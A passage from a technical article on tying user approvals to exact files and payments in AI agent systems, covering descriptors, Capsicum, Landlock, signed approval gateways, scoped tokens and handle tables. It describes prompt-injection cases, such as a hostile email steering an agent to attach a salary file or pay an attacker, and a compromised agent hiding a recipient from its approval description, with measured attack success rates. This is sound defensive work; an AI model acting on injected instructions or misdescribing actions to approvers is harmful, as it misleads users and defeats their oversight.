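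3. Another process renames .env to report.txt.
4. The converter opens "report.txt" relative to the folder and reads the passwords.

Capsicum worked correctly here, and WASI would have produced the same result, since the lookup never left the folder. The user had approved one file, but the converter received a right to the whole folder and a name to look up in it. An attacker who controlled the converter would not need the renaming in step 3, because the converter could open .env directly.

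In the second version, the broker passes the descriptor it inspected in step 1. The renaming has no effect because the converter has no name to resolve. The converter also cannot reach .env because it has no folder to search.

The earlier notation makes the difference precise. Let o be the approved file, and let F(d, s) be the set of files that a program can reach through folder d in state s. A folder handle guarantees only that the target is somewhere in the folder when the tool uses it:

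Bind(a, s_u) ∈ F(d, s_u)

Approval of one file requires something stronger:

Bind(a, s_u) = o

A file handle provides this directly. A folder handle provides it only if o is the sole file in the folder and nobody can change that before the tool finishes.

That exception is useful for programs that expect a folder. The broker can create an empty folder that only it can write to, copy the approved files into it, and pass the program a read-only handle for that folder. Names inside the folder still have to be resolved, but only the broker can change where they lead. Copying the files also keeps their contents fixed, as long as the broker doesn't change the copies. However, the broker has to know in advance which files the program will read. For a compiler that reads thousands of files, approving the whole folder and keeping secrets out of it is usually more practical.

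WASI runtimes usually grant folders, but a component that needs just one file doesn't have to use the file functions at all. Under WASI 0.3, a developer could define the converter's interface like this:

```wit
package example:tools;

world converter {
    export convert: async func(report: stream<u8>) -> string;
}
```

A world is a list of what a component imports and exports, and this one imports nothing. The broker reads the approved file through its own descriptor and streams the bytes to the converter, which never receives a path or a folder. A language's standard library may add imports that the tool never uses, so the broker should check the finished component's import list as well as the developer's definition.

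### Wassette: WebAssembly tools for agents

Microsoft's *Introducing Wassette* (2025) applied this approach to agents. Wassette runs WebAssembly components as tools in the Wasmtime runtime and connects them to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Each component starts without access to files or the network. In Microsoft's demonstration, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot uses a component to fetch a blog post, but must first ask the user to let the component contact opensource.microsoft.com. A malicious component that obtained private data would have trouble sending it to a server the user had not approved.

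Wassette restricts what a tool can reach, but its approvals still rely heavily on names. The user approves the fetch component by an online registry address ending in "latest". This label normally refers to the publisher's most recent release, so the address does not identify the exact code that will run. Components can carry signatures, which show who published them but not whether this is the version that somebody reviewed. Approving the reviewed version's content hash would tie the approval to that exact code.

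The permissions have the same limitation because they identify resources by name. An example policy in Microsoft's *What is Wassette?* uses paths to grant read and write access to everything under a workspace folder and read access to config/app.yaml. If another program replaces app.yaml, the policy applies to the new file. Similarly, a host name such as opensource.microsoft.com does not fix which server will answer.

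Microsoft also switched off Copilot's built-in fetch and browser tools for the demonstration so that Copilot would use the new component. A developer who wants the restriction to hold would have to keep them off, because Wassette does not control tools that run outside it. An agent that still had the built-in tools could use them to contact any site.

### Porting costs and the Landlock alternative

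Both systems require developers to change existing tools. Capsicum suits a program that opens everything it needs and then processes it, such as the converter. WASI requires more work because developers have to compile the tool to WebAssembly. Microsoft acknowledges that developers would have to rewrite existing MCP servers as functions instead of standalone servers, and calls this the biggest barrier to adoption. Some tools cannot move to WASI yet because no active WASI proposal covers starting ordinary programs. For example, the deployment script from the earlier example could not launch its upload program.

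Landlock, part of the Linux kernel since 2021, requires much less work from developers. A launcher lists the folders and files a program may use and what it may do with each, then applies these rules to itself and starts the program. The program still calls `open` with ordinary paths, so compilers, test runners and Python scripts work unmodified if the rules cover everything they need. The program and its children cannot remove the rules, and the launcher doesn't need administrator rights.

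The launcher identifies each permitted folder or file with an open descriptor, and the kernel attaches the rule to that object instead of the path string. An attacker can't get around the rule by re-pointing report.txt at a private file outside the permitted set, because the kernel checks the file that the lookup reaches. Landlock also refuses to move or link a file into a folder where the program would gain more access to it, the problem that CheriBSD's manual leaves to the developer.

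But programs under Landlock still resolve names when they use them. If P is the set of permitted files, Landlock guarantees that Bind(a, s_u) ∈ P, which is the same kind of guarantee a folder handle gives. If both report.txt and .env are in P, renaming .env to report.txt still makes the converter open the passwords. A rule for report.txt alone would block that, but it would also block the new file created when an editor saves the report by writing a separate file and renaming it to report.txt.

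A broker on Linux can combine Landlock with descriptor passing, since Landlock's rules do not affect files that are already open. The broker passes the approved report as a descriptor and lets the converter open only the system libraries it needs to start, so the converter can read the report but cannot open the user's other files. This comes close to what Capsicum offers and requires few changes to the tool, but Landlock does not attach a list of rights to each descriptor. A converter running under the user's account could therefore still call `fchmod` on the report. Running it under a separate account that does not own the file prevents this.

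## Fixing a remote action with stored requests, scoped tokens and version conditions

A file descriptor works because the kernel that keeps the table of open files also carries out every read and write. If a user asks an agent to "pay Alice 40 euros", the objects are two accounts in a bank's database, and the user's kernel has no entry for either. The broker can hold a descriptor for its connection to the bank, but each request over that connection still identifies the accounts by name or number, which the bank looks up when the request arrives.

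The broker can fix the action in three other ways. It can store the request when the user approves it and send only the stored copy. It can use a scoped token, so that the bank refuses any request outside the approval. It can add a version condition, so that the bank refuses the request if a record has changed since the approval. The bank must support the token and the version condition, but the broker can store requests on its own.

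### Turning "pay Alice" into a stored request

The model's text leaves most of the payment undecided. The broker looks Alice up in the user's saved payees, asks which one the user means if there are two, and writes out the complete payment:

```json
{
  "action": "pay",
  "from_account": "acct-1093",
  "payee_account": "acct-5521",
  "payee_name": "Alice Moreau",
  "amount": "40.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
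  "expires": "2026-10-07T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The broker then converts the request to a canonical form, a single agreed way of writing it, and hashes the result to get a digest. Without this conversion, the same request could produce different digests, because JSON allows fields in any order and with any spacing. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) is a standard that fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the format of numbers.

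Both sides have to follow the scheme exactly. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested an approval protocol from Microsoft that wrote decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the scheme's. Three of five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. This mistake is safe because it makes the checker refuse a valid request, but it would make a payment system unreliable.

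JCS doesn't determine which fields matter. Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack that supplies two amounts, 10,000 and −10,000, which add up to zero and so pass a check on the total. Their remedy is a closed schema, a fixed list of fields for each tool that allows only one amount and rejects any other field.

They built these ideas into a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up), which acts as the broker and runs on a separate computer from the agent. It would handle the payment as follows:

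1. The agent sends the payment call to the gateway, with an optional explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway converts the call to a canonical description Δ and computes h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ)). The agent's explanation is not part of Δ.
3. If the policy requires approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.
4. The user opens an approval page on their phone. The page shows a card that the gateway has generated from Δ.
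5. If the user agrees, the phone signs a challenge with a passkey, a private key that the agent can't reach.
6. The agent retries with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as consumed and executes the stored Δ.

The challenge in step 5 is

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, approval identifier, nonce, g}))

where the tag identifies the protocol version, the nonce is a fresh random value, and g is the digest of any standing permission that the user grants at the same time. A signature over c therefore covers this payment and this approval, and nobody can transfer it to another.

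In step 6, the agent doesn't need to send the arguments again. If it does and their digest differs from h, the gateway executes nothing. Marking the approval as consumed is an atomic operation, so two simultaneous retries can't both succeed.

This still doesn't guarantee exactly one payment. If the connection fails after the bank has moved the money but before its reply arrives, the broker can't determine whether to try again. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique value that the broker attaches to the request. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for gateways between agents and applications, recommends such keys for high-risk writes.

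Common agent frameworks often lack even the basic binding. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight approval mechanisms for it. In four, including those in LangGraph and Agno, someone could change the action after it was approved, through the documented interface for resuming a paused run, an altered message history or a later hook. Three resisted every attempt, and one could be bypassed only by someone who could write to its session database. In five frameworks, restoring an earlier state of the run and resuming it made the approved action execute twice.

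### Why the user must see the stored payment

A digest protects the user only if the user saw what it covers. Many approval dialogs show a description that the agent wrote, and an agent under an attacker's control can describe one payment while requesting another.

Kodathala and colleagues illustrate this with an email. A user asks the agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent adds a hidden copy to another address but leaves that recipient out of its description. The card that ASU generates from the stored call lists both recipients in its title and puts the agent's description in a box marked as untrusted. Since some products now let a model approve actions, they tested 15 language models as approvers. All 15 approved the request when shown only the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

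Over a larger set of 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the agent's description and 98% from the card. They also refused 16% of harmless requests from the card but none from the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, in which message bodies contained placeholder text that looked wrong to the models. Without those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

On the card, ASU also makes invisible characters visible, since an attacker could use hundreds of them to push part of a request off the screen. It marks the argument names that the agent chose, so that an argument called "Verified" doesn't look like a statement from the gateway. By contrast, when Kodathala and colleagues tested the form prompts in the Model Context Protocol, the client showed whatever text the tool's server wrote. Payments of 10 and 10,000 to two different accounts produced identical prompts,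 and both went through after the user accepted.

For payments, the card has to show the field that decides where the money goes. A sample card from Google's Agent Payments Protocol displays a payee name that the merchant chooses, but the signed approval is tied to a payee identifier, so two payees called Alice could look the same on screen. European rules for remote payments already require that the payer see the amount and payee, and that the authentication code become invalid if either changes.

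Showing only the payee and amount isn't enough for actions in general. In a test with a simulated approver who overlooks some details, that shorter display let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% for the full card. Some attacks changed an email's text or added a recipient, which the shorter display didn't show.

### What ASU's experiments measured

Kodathala and colleagues ran their experiments with language models and simulated approvers, without human participants. They had to assume the approvers' error rates, so the results show how the designs differ but can't predict how often real users would catch an attack.

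Binding had the clearest effect. Four of the scripted attacks act after approval, by changing the arguments, reusing an old approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, or re-pointing a symbolic link. All four succeeded every time against an approval that covered only a session, and never against ASU. This is expected from the design, since the gateway accepts an approval only for the request it stored.

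The benefit of the card depended on the approver. They replayed 609 combinations of user tasks and injected instructions from AgentDojo, with the agent falsely claiming to carry out the user's task:

| Approver | Card written by the agent | ASU card | ASU card without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the displayed action with the task | 54% of attacks succeed | 3% | Not reported in the main results |
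| Believes the agent's words whenever they are visible | 54% | 54% | 5% |

Leaving the explanation out is therefore safer if a hurried person will read the card. This precaution was unnecessary for the language models, since removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model.

The phone made no measurable difference. A trusted card on the agent's own computer performed as well as the phone in 137 of 140 test conditions, and the other three differed because only the ASU version offered standing permissions. But none of the experiments gave the attacker control of that computer's display, which is when a separate device should help. The phone's signature also lets a third party verify later which request the user's key approved.

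The phone also has a weakness, because a passkey signs a challenge without displaying it. The user has to trust the approval page to show the payment that matches the challenge. Kodathala and colleagues analysed the protocol with Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols. The proof that the user approved the executed action assumes that the page shows the matching payment. When they removed this assumption, Tamarin found the expected attack.

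An attacker who kept sending approval requests eventually succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials even with ASU's limits on such requests, and in all trials without the limits. Standing permissions cut the success rate of the attack that changed the recipient from 20% to zero for the simulated careful approver, but raised it from 30% to 70% for the one who often approved without reading, because one careless tap also approved the later uses.

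### Checking a payment that a web page assembles

Many websites have no API, so an agent has to fill in a form as a person would. The page's own code then builds the request, so a broker can't store the exact request beforehand. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the request as it leaves the browser.

Suppose the form shows Alice as the payee. The browser reads the form's fields, including hidden ones, and displays them on a card outside the page, where the page can't alter it. After the user approves, the page's code replaces Alice's account with a different account as it submits the form. The browser compares the recipient and amount in the outgoing request with those on the card, finds that the recipient is different, and cancels the payment.

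This check runs later than the one by Jiang and colleagues, who looked for changes to the page just before the click, so it can catch a change during the click that theirs would miss. It also doesn't interrupt the user over a harmless change elsewhere on the page.

However, it covers less than a stored request does. The main description of the check mentions only the recipient and amount, so a page might be able to change the currency or turn a single payment into a monthly one. The check also ignores formatting differences and compares the digits of the amount. If it discards decimal points, 40.00 and 4000 would match, so a developer should convert both amounts to numbers in the same currency before comparing them.

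Irshad and colleagues tested the complete system in 293 trials with several language models. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without an approval step and in 72% with a dialog based on the page's own button labels. With the card, no attacks succeeded. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card, compared with 80% without an approval step.

The zero is weak evidence of how real people would respond, because the simulated user refused every action that the card marked as high-risk. It does show that the system flagged or cancelled the attacks in this test set, including one in which the page swapped the payee on submission. The paper leaves systematic tests of pages that change to future work, and it gives the number of test scenarios as 24 in most places but ten in another.

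### Where the account number came from

Storing a payment preserves its details exactly, even if they are wrong. If a hostile email gives a new account number for Alice and the model copies it, the broker will store that number and the card will display it. To catch the error, the user would have to notice that the number is unfamiliar.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) adds a check on the source of each value. The policy lists which sources may determine each important field. For the payment, it could require the payee's account to come from the user's saved payees. An email could supply the reference text, which the bank only passes on, but it couldn't determine the account or trigger a second payment.

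The gateway in this design creates a manifest, a record with a digest for the canonical action. Three kinds of permission have to refer to the same manifest before anything runs:

- **Permission for the fields.** Each protected value has an approved source.
- **Permission for the effect.** Trusted code has worked out what the receiving system will do with the request, and has accepted that effect. This matters most for content that the receiver interprets, such as a database command or a change to a program.
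- **Permission for the invocation.** The call may happen now, this many times. The gateway uses up this permission and receives a lease, without which the action can't run.

The manifest also records the policy version, the user the action runs for and a snapshot of the trusted data, so the gateway rejects the action if any of them changes. ASU's descriptor covers the request and who made it, but doesn't record where each argument came from.

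In 400 test episodes with coding agents, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that ran without all three permissions. The agents safely completed the task in 231 episodes. Of the other 169 episodes, 73 failed because the gateway couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because nothing authorised the effect, and 35 because the authorised action didn't accomplish the task. The system also recorded no unauthorised actions among the 204 it admitted in tests based on AgentDojo.

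These results depend on people writing correct policies. A rule that let emails supply account numbers would authorise the payment to the attacker. An audit of the policies for 24 tools initially found 18 problems, such as rules that accepted approval in free text. The system also can't ensure that an outside service acts exactly once, which again requires the service to recognise repeated requests.

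### Giving a tool a token for one payment

So far the broker has sent the payment itself. Sometimes a separate tool has to contact the bank, and it needs a credential to do so. Most credentials on the web are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. A token's scopes are labels for what it permits, and they are often broad, such as "payments". A tool with such a token could pay anyone, and so could someone who stole the token.

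Agents can leak tokens through prompts, logs, code repositories and automated build systems, according to Zhu and colleagues. Their reference gateway limits each combination of key and network address to 240 requests a minute, but if every request could pay 40 euros, each combination could still pay 9,600 euros a minute. By default, the gateway turns write requests into drafts for a person to approve, and the agent's own credential can't approve them.

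A macaroon is a kind of token that its holder can narrow without asking the service. Google researchers introduced the design in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that computes a short code from a key and a message, which nobody can produce without the key. The bank starts with a secret key K and a token identifier, and each restriction, called a caveat, adds a step:

σ₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, c₁)

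σ₂ = HMAC(σ₁, c₂), and so on up to σₙ

The token contains the identifier, the caveats c₁ to cₙ and only the last code, σₙ. Suppose the broker holds a macaroon that permits payments from the user's account. Before passing it to a tool, the broker adds three caveats:

- c₁: the payee's account is acct-5521
- c₂: the amount is 40.00 EUR
- c₃: the time is before 18:00

It computes the new code from the old one and discards the old one. The tool could add further caveats but can't remove c₃, because that would require σ₂, which it can't compute from σ₃. A macaroon's permissions can therefore only be narrowed, like a descriptor's rights in Capsicum. When the tool presents the token, the bank recomputes the whole chain from K and checks every caveat against the payment.

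The tool can still present the token twice. Each payment meets all three caveats, so the bank makes both unless it also records which tokens it has already accepted. A "payee is Alice" caveat would have a different weakness, because the bank would resolve the name at payment time. In general, if R is the set of requests that a token permits, the bank guarantees only that a request it accepts belongs to R. A folder handle gives the same kind of guarantee for files. The bank's guarantee matches the approval only if R contains just the approved payment and the bank accepts it only once.

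A **pre-signed URL** applies a similar idea to files in cloud storage. The broker signs a web address, a method such as download or upload, and an expiry time. Anyone who has the address can make that request until it expires. But a download address usually identifies the file by name, so if someone replaces the file, the same address returns the new one unless the broker included a version identifier. An upload address may accept any content if the signature doesn't cover a hash of the content.

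OAuth is the most common standard for giving applications limited access to online accounts. Its extension for Rich Authorization Requests, RFC 9396, replaces a broad scope with structured details:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "40.00" },
  "creditorName": "Alice Moreau",
  "creditorAccount": { "id": "acct-5521" }
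}]
```

The user approves these details, and the bank then has to compare each payment with them. The standard provides the format, but each service defines what the fields mean and whether a token is good for one payment or several. Kodathala and colleagues point out that when these details are used for agents, the requesting application commonly supplies them, and the result is a bearer token without the user's signature on the details. If the agent controls that application, it also controls what the user sees.

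Proof of possession protects a token against theft. The service ties the token to a private key, and the client has to create a new signature with that key for every request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. In DPoP, an OAuth standard for this, the signature covers the request's method, address and time, along with a hash of the token, but not the amount or payee in the request body. A compromised tool that holds the key can therefore still sign for any payment the token allows.

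*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026), a draft specification, combines these elements for bank transfers. The agent presents a token signed by the institution and proves that it holds the matching key. If the transfer passes a policy check, the agent receives a second token that works once. Fernandez also argues that checking each request alone isn't enough. In a simulation of 500 transfers that were each acceptable individually, a policy that ignored past requests approved all 500, while one that considered them approved two before requiring further review.

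ASU has a token mode that ties the token directly to the approved action. The gateway signs a short-lived token containing the digest h, the intended recipient service, an expiry time and a unique number. The service computes the digest of the request it receives, compares it with h, and refuses any token whose number it has already seen.

| Token | What the bank accepts | What a thief could do with the token alone |
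|---|---|---|
| Bearer token with a "payments" scope | Any payment from the account | Pay anyone until it expires |
| Macaroon, or token with rich details, for 40 euros to Alice | Payments that match | Repeat the payment, unless the bank records each use |
| Any of these, tied to a key | The same payments, if the client signs with the key | Nothing |
| Single-use token for the request's digest | The approved payment, once | Trigger the approved payment, at most once |

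The single-use token comes closest to a handle for one file, but the bank has to compute the same digest from the same canonical form, and few services offer this today.

### Refusing the payment if the record has changed

Suppose the stored request identifies Alice as payee 7 in the user's address book at the bank, instead of giving her account number. After the approval, someone edits payee 7 to point to a different account. The broker sends exactly the request that the user approved, and the money goes to the wrong place. If r is the stored request, then r is identical at the check and at the use, but

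Bind(r, s_c) ≠ Bind(r, s_u)

because the state of the bank's records has changed. Using Alice's account number avoids this particular failure. Other facts can still change, however. If the 40 euros settle an invoice and the user pays it from another app while the approval is pending, the stored request pays it a second time.

HTTP, the protocol that web services use, has a mechanism for this. A server can label each version of a resource with an ETag, a short string that changes when the resource does. A client that wants to act only on the version it saw returns that string in an If-Match header. For the payment, the exchange could work like this:

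1. The broker asks the bank to create a draft payment to payee 7. No money moves yet.
2. The bank looks up payee 7 and stores the draft with the account number it found. It returns the draft's contents and the ETag "v3".
3. The broker shows the user the account, name and amount from the draft.
4. After approval, the broker asks the bank to execute the draft, with the condition that it is still version "v3":

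```http
PUT /payment-drafts/991/ HTTP/1.1
Host: bank.example
If-Match: "v3"
Content-Type: application/json

{"status": "execute"}
```

If the draft has changed, the bank makes no payment and returns status 412, "Precondition Failed". The broker then has to fetch the new version and ask the user again. This sequence works like opening a file before inspecting it, because the bank resolves the name first and the user then approves what the bank found.

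The If-Match condition covers only the resource that the request addresses. If the draft had stored "payee 7" instead of the account number, an edit to the address book might not have changed the draft's ETag. The invoice also needs its own check unless the bank includes the invoice's status in the draft's version. The bank has to compare the version and make the payment in one transaction, or another change could occur in between. Some services ignore If-Match, so a broker has to confirm that the service refuses an outdated version before relying on it.

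Zhu and colleagues include a more flexible version in OpenPort. Before approval, the gateway calculates a state witness:

w = H(C(W(t, x)))

Here t is the tool, x contains the arguments, and W selects the relevant facts about the current state. C puts them into canonical form and H hashes them. When the action is due to run, the gateway recalculates the witness from the current state and refuses the action if the result differs from w. The agent should then request a new preview and a new approval rather than simply retry.

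For the payment, W could return Alice's account number and whether the invoice is unpaid. A change to her postal address would then not block the payment, which avoids the problem Zheng and colleagues raised with version numbers. But if W leaves out the invoice's status, the gateway will pay the invoice even if it has already been settled.

OpenPort also has a hash that covers the tool, the arguments and a summary of the expected impact. Zhu and colleagues explain that this hash ties the execution to the reviewed request, but doesn't fully protect against changes to the underlying data while an approval is waiting. The state witness is optional in the specification, and their evaluation of the core protocol doesn't cover it. If a gateway calculated the witness and then sent a separate command to the database, there would be a short gap between the check and the write, so the comparison should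 be in the same transaction as the write.

### Names that other systems resolve after the request leaves

Even a stored request with a narrow token and a version condition passes through systems that interpret it again. Four kinds of lookup in these systems are worth checking.

**Host names.** The request goes to bank.example, which the domain name system (DNS) translates into a network address when the broker connects. A broker that checks the address and then lets its network library look the name up again has a check-then-use gap. This is most dangerous when the check is meant to keep an agent away from internal servers, because the second lookup can return an internal address. The broker should look the name up once, check the address and connect to that same address. It should still verify the server's certificate against the name bank.example, since a correct address doesn't prove the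 server's identity.

A server can redirect the client to another location, and for some redirects the client repeats the same method and body there. A library that follows them automatically could send the approved payment request to a server the user never approved. For an action that changes something, the broker should turn off automatic redirects and treat the new location as a new request. It should also never forward the token to a different host without a fresh check.

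Some labels can move to a new target, such as a branch name in a repository, the "latest" label in the Wassette example, or a phone number that a payment service links to whichever account its owner has registered. The broker should resolve the label before approval and store the permanent identifier behind it, such as a content hash, a commit or an account number. If the service accepts only the label, the broker can't guarantee the target by itself and needs the service to offer a version condition or a draft.

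**Parsers.** The "two readers" failures that Joshi describes also affect requests sent over a network. If a JSON request contains the field "amount" twice, one program may use the first value and another the last, so the broker could check 40 while the bank pays 4,000. Servers that handle the same HTTP traffic in turn can also place the boundary between two requests at different points. The broker should parse the agent's request once, reject duplicate or unknown fields, and write a new request from the parsed values. This removes ambiguities that the agent introduced, but the bank's own systems may still interpret a well-formed request in different ways.

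The broker can at least detect some of these failures from the bank's receipt. If the receipt gives the credited account and amount, the broker can compare them with the stored request and alert the user to any difference. By then the money has moved, so this helps only if the bank can still reverse the payment.

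## Giving a language model handles it cannot forge

In most of the examples so far, a broker gave a handle to a tool or kept it. But the model selects which file to attach or which payment to send, and it can only output text. It has no table of open files, so it cannot hold a descriptor. If it outputs the number 7, that number refers to nothing until other software looks it up.

The harness therefore keeps the real handles and gives the model a label for each one, as the kernel does for a Unix program and the runtime does for a WASI program.

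### A handle table for one session

Suppose a user asks an agent to email this quarter's report to Alice. Earlier in the session, the agent opened a salary file to check a total. When the agent is ready to send the email, the harness holds three handles:

| Label | What the harness holds | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| f-8c1 | Descriptor for report.txt | Read, attach |
| f-2e9 | Descriptor for salaries.csv | Read, attach |
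| r-5d4 | Alice's address, from the user's contacts | Receive email |

Each entry gets into the table and out again in four steps:

1. The broker resolves a name, applies the policy and keeps the resulting handle.
2. The harness stores the handle under a new label. It tells the model the label and what it stands for.
3. The model writes a call such as `send_email(attachment="f-8c1", to="r-5d4")`.
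4. The harness looks up both labels, checks that each entry permits this use, and passes the descriptor and the address to the email tool.

The lookup in step 4 needs very little code:

```python
def resolve(session, label, use):
    entry = session.table.get(label)
    if entry is None or entry.expired():
        raise Refused("no such handle")
    if use not in entry.permitted_uses:
        raise Refused("handle does not permit this")
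    return entry.handle
```

The table has to be somewhere the agent cannot write to. If the harness saved it in the project folder, for example, the agent could use a shell command to change what f-8c1 refers to.

One of the three ways the model can get a label wrong is by inventing one, such as f-999. The table has no such entry, so the harness rejects the call. Like descriptor numbers, the labels don't have to be secret, as long as each session has its own table.

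The model might also repeat an old label, since a conversation can contain labels for files the harness closed hours ago. The harness should never assign the same label twice, so that it can refuse these too. Unix reuses descriptor numbers, so a program that keeps the number of a closed file may later read a different file through it.

Finally, the model might write f-2e9 instead of f-8c1. Because f-2e9 is current and permits attaching, the harness emails the salary file to Alice.

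### Choosing the wrong valid handle

The last mistake is a designation error: the model picks an object that it has permission to use but that the user did not mean. Let T(ℓ) be the object stored under label ℓ, and let o be the object the user had in mind. The table ensures that

Bind(ℓ, s_c) = Bind(ℓ, s_u) = T(ℓ)

so nobody can change what the label refers to between the check and the use. The user also needs T(ℓ) = o, but the table doesn't record o. No check of the capability alone can detect the error, because the capability is genuine.

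In Hardy's compiler example, capabilities solved the problem because the user chose the output file and passed the capability for it. In an agent, the model chooses the file, often after reading text written by strangers. An attacker who writes "attach the salary file as well" in an email doesn't need to know the label f-2e9, because the model will find it in the conversation.

The harness can leave the agent fewer wrong choices. If it removes the salary file from the table once the agent has checked the total, only one file remains to attach. It can also let the agent read the salary file but not attach it. Both measures require the developer to know which handles each step of the task needs.

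### Handles that also hide the content

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) uses a handle table to keep private data out of the model's text. When a tool returns an invoice, for example, trusted software called the gateway stores it and gives the model a reference ID and a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. The record for each ID lists who may use it, in which session, until when, for which version of the object, and to which outside destinations the system may send the object.

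To email the invoice, the model proposes a request containing the ID. The gateway adds the caller and session, and a policy engine approves or refuses that exact request. A separate executor, the only component that can send email, checks the approval and then replaces the ID with the stored invoice. The model can pass the ID around but can't use it to read the invoice.

Ma and Schmid prove a confinement theorem for a simplified version that gives the model IDs without summaries. They assume that an attacker fully controls the software running the model. The theorem states that someone who knew only the IDs and harmless details, such as data types, could imitate everything this attacker sees, with an error of at most

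min(1, q · N / 2^κ) + ε

Here q is the number of guesses the attacker makes, N is the number of valid IDs, κ is the length of an ID in bits, and ε allows for IDs that are not perfectly random. With a million valid 128-bit IDs and a billion guesses, the first term is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, so the attacker learns practically nothing about the stored data.

The theorem covers where private data can go, not whether the model uses an ID correctly. Ma and Schmid write that it "does not, by itself, authorize where a valid handle may be used". The executor and the policy determine that. If the policy allows attachments to Alice, the system will send her the salary file even though the model has never read it.

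The results with GPT-4o mini fit this division. In AgentDojo, 31.5% of 629 attacks succeeded without a defence, and four (0.6%) succeeded with SecureClaw. In three of the four, the policy allowed the type of action, but the attacker had chosen the person it was directed at or the approval lacked some context. In the other, the agent applied a permitted action to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid suggest a policy that specifies people and objects more precisely. When there was no attack, the agent completed 61% of tasks with SecureClaw, compared with 70% without a defence.

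On AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks of private data, the share of attacks that exposed something fell from 94% to 3%. A small follow-up test suggests that the handles caused this improvement. When Ma and Schmid switched the handles off, private data appeared in messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacks, and in none when they were on. Switching off the executor's checks with the handles on caused no such leaks.

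The deployed system gives a weaker guarantee than the theorem because it includes summaries. These keep up to 512 characters of each text field, so a secret near the start of an email reaches the model. Ma and Schmid compared summaries for 122 pairs of inputs that differed in one private detail, and the summaries revealed the difference in 35 pairs. The gateway also has to recognise which fields are private. When the researchers made it miss 1% of these fields at random, protected values leaked in 18 of 496 attacks. When it missed 20%, values leaked in 85.

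### Program variables as labels

Some agents write short programs instead of making separate tool calls. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a compiler to check the model's choices in such programs before anything runs. Their system is written in Scala, a programming language with strict types. A developer's program requests code from the model at a certain point, and the compiler treats that code as if the developer had written it there. The code can use only the variables available at that point, so those variables serve as the handle table.

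If the model invents a variable, the compiler rejects the code and returns an error, and the model can try again. The compiler also rejects a value of the wrong type, such as a contact where a tool expects a file. It accepts or rejects the code as a whole. In one example, the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the program expects a number. The compiler rejects the code, so none of it runs and the balance stays at 100.

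An optional Scala feature called capture checking also controls how long the model's code can keep a capability. Suppose the developer's program makes a capability called `io`, which permits reading files, available inside one block of code. The model might write either of these:

```scala
readFile(io, "/etc/hosts")          // accepted
(p: String) => readFile(io, p)      // rejected
```

The first line reads a file and returns its text. The second returns a function that could read files after the block has ended. The compiler records that this function contains `io` and rejects the code before it runs, because the function would leave the block. A handle table with expiry times would catch a late use only when it happened.

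However, `readFile` takes a path. The capability grants a general right to read files, and the path determines which file the program opens when it runs. If another process points the path at a different file after the compiler's check, the program reads that file instead. To avoid this, the developer could open the approved report first and make only that open file available as a variable.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that code with correct types can still call the wrong tool. It can also attach the wrong file, because if the report and the salary file are both variables of the same type, the compiler will accept either one. The protection also depends on a Scala setting that stops code from starting outside programs or looking up functions by name while it runs.

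Of the 949 AgentDojo attacks run on each model, seven succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini. The main results compare these figures with published results for two other defences, which let at most one attack per model succeed. The comparison does not include an undefended agent.

Writing typed code is also harder for the model. LACUNA solved 76% of 392 simulated customer-service tasks with DeepSeek's V4 Flash, while an agent that made ordinary tool calls solved 90%. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, although Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. The compiler rejected 89% of the code that a weaker model wrote for one group of tasks.

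### What "capability-based" systems pass to the tool

In several recent systems, "capability" means a permission that the harness checks against the model's request. This check can limit an agent effectively, but the tool may still receive a name and resolve it again.

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which protects coding agents that divide work among sub-agents. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call proposes the permissions the task needs, based only on the user's request and the names of the project's files. Trusted code checks this proposal and fixes it as an upper limit. Each sub-agent then receives only part of these permissions. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests can't edit source code, so a hostile instruction in the test output can't make it plant a backdoor.

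The harness stores these permissions outside the model's reach, but the model still asks for files by path. For a path p and a permitted folder π, CapScope checks

within(canon(p), π)

where canon resolves symbolic links and "..". The file tools then take the path as a string and the kernel resolves it again, so a link that someone re-points in between can lead outside π. Bouras and colleagues themselves classify CapScope as a reference monitor, a component that checks every request, and not as an object-capability system.

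*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes AgentCap, a system that issues a signed token for each call that passes its policy. The token lists the agent, session, action, resource, the agent's declared purpose, an expiry time and a call limit. An agent can pass a token to another agent but can't extend its lifetime or raise its call limit. A gateway verifies the token and forwards the call to the tool's server.

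The token's listed contents do not include the call's arguments. For a payment, the resource might be "bank_account/transfers", which doesn't identify the payee. The policy can check where the payee's account number came from before it issues the token, but the token doesn't record that number. So the trusted software around the agent has to make sure the call it sends has the same arguments as the call the policy checked. The tool's server still looks up any names in those arguments.

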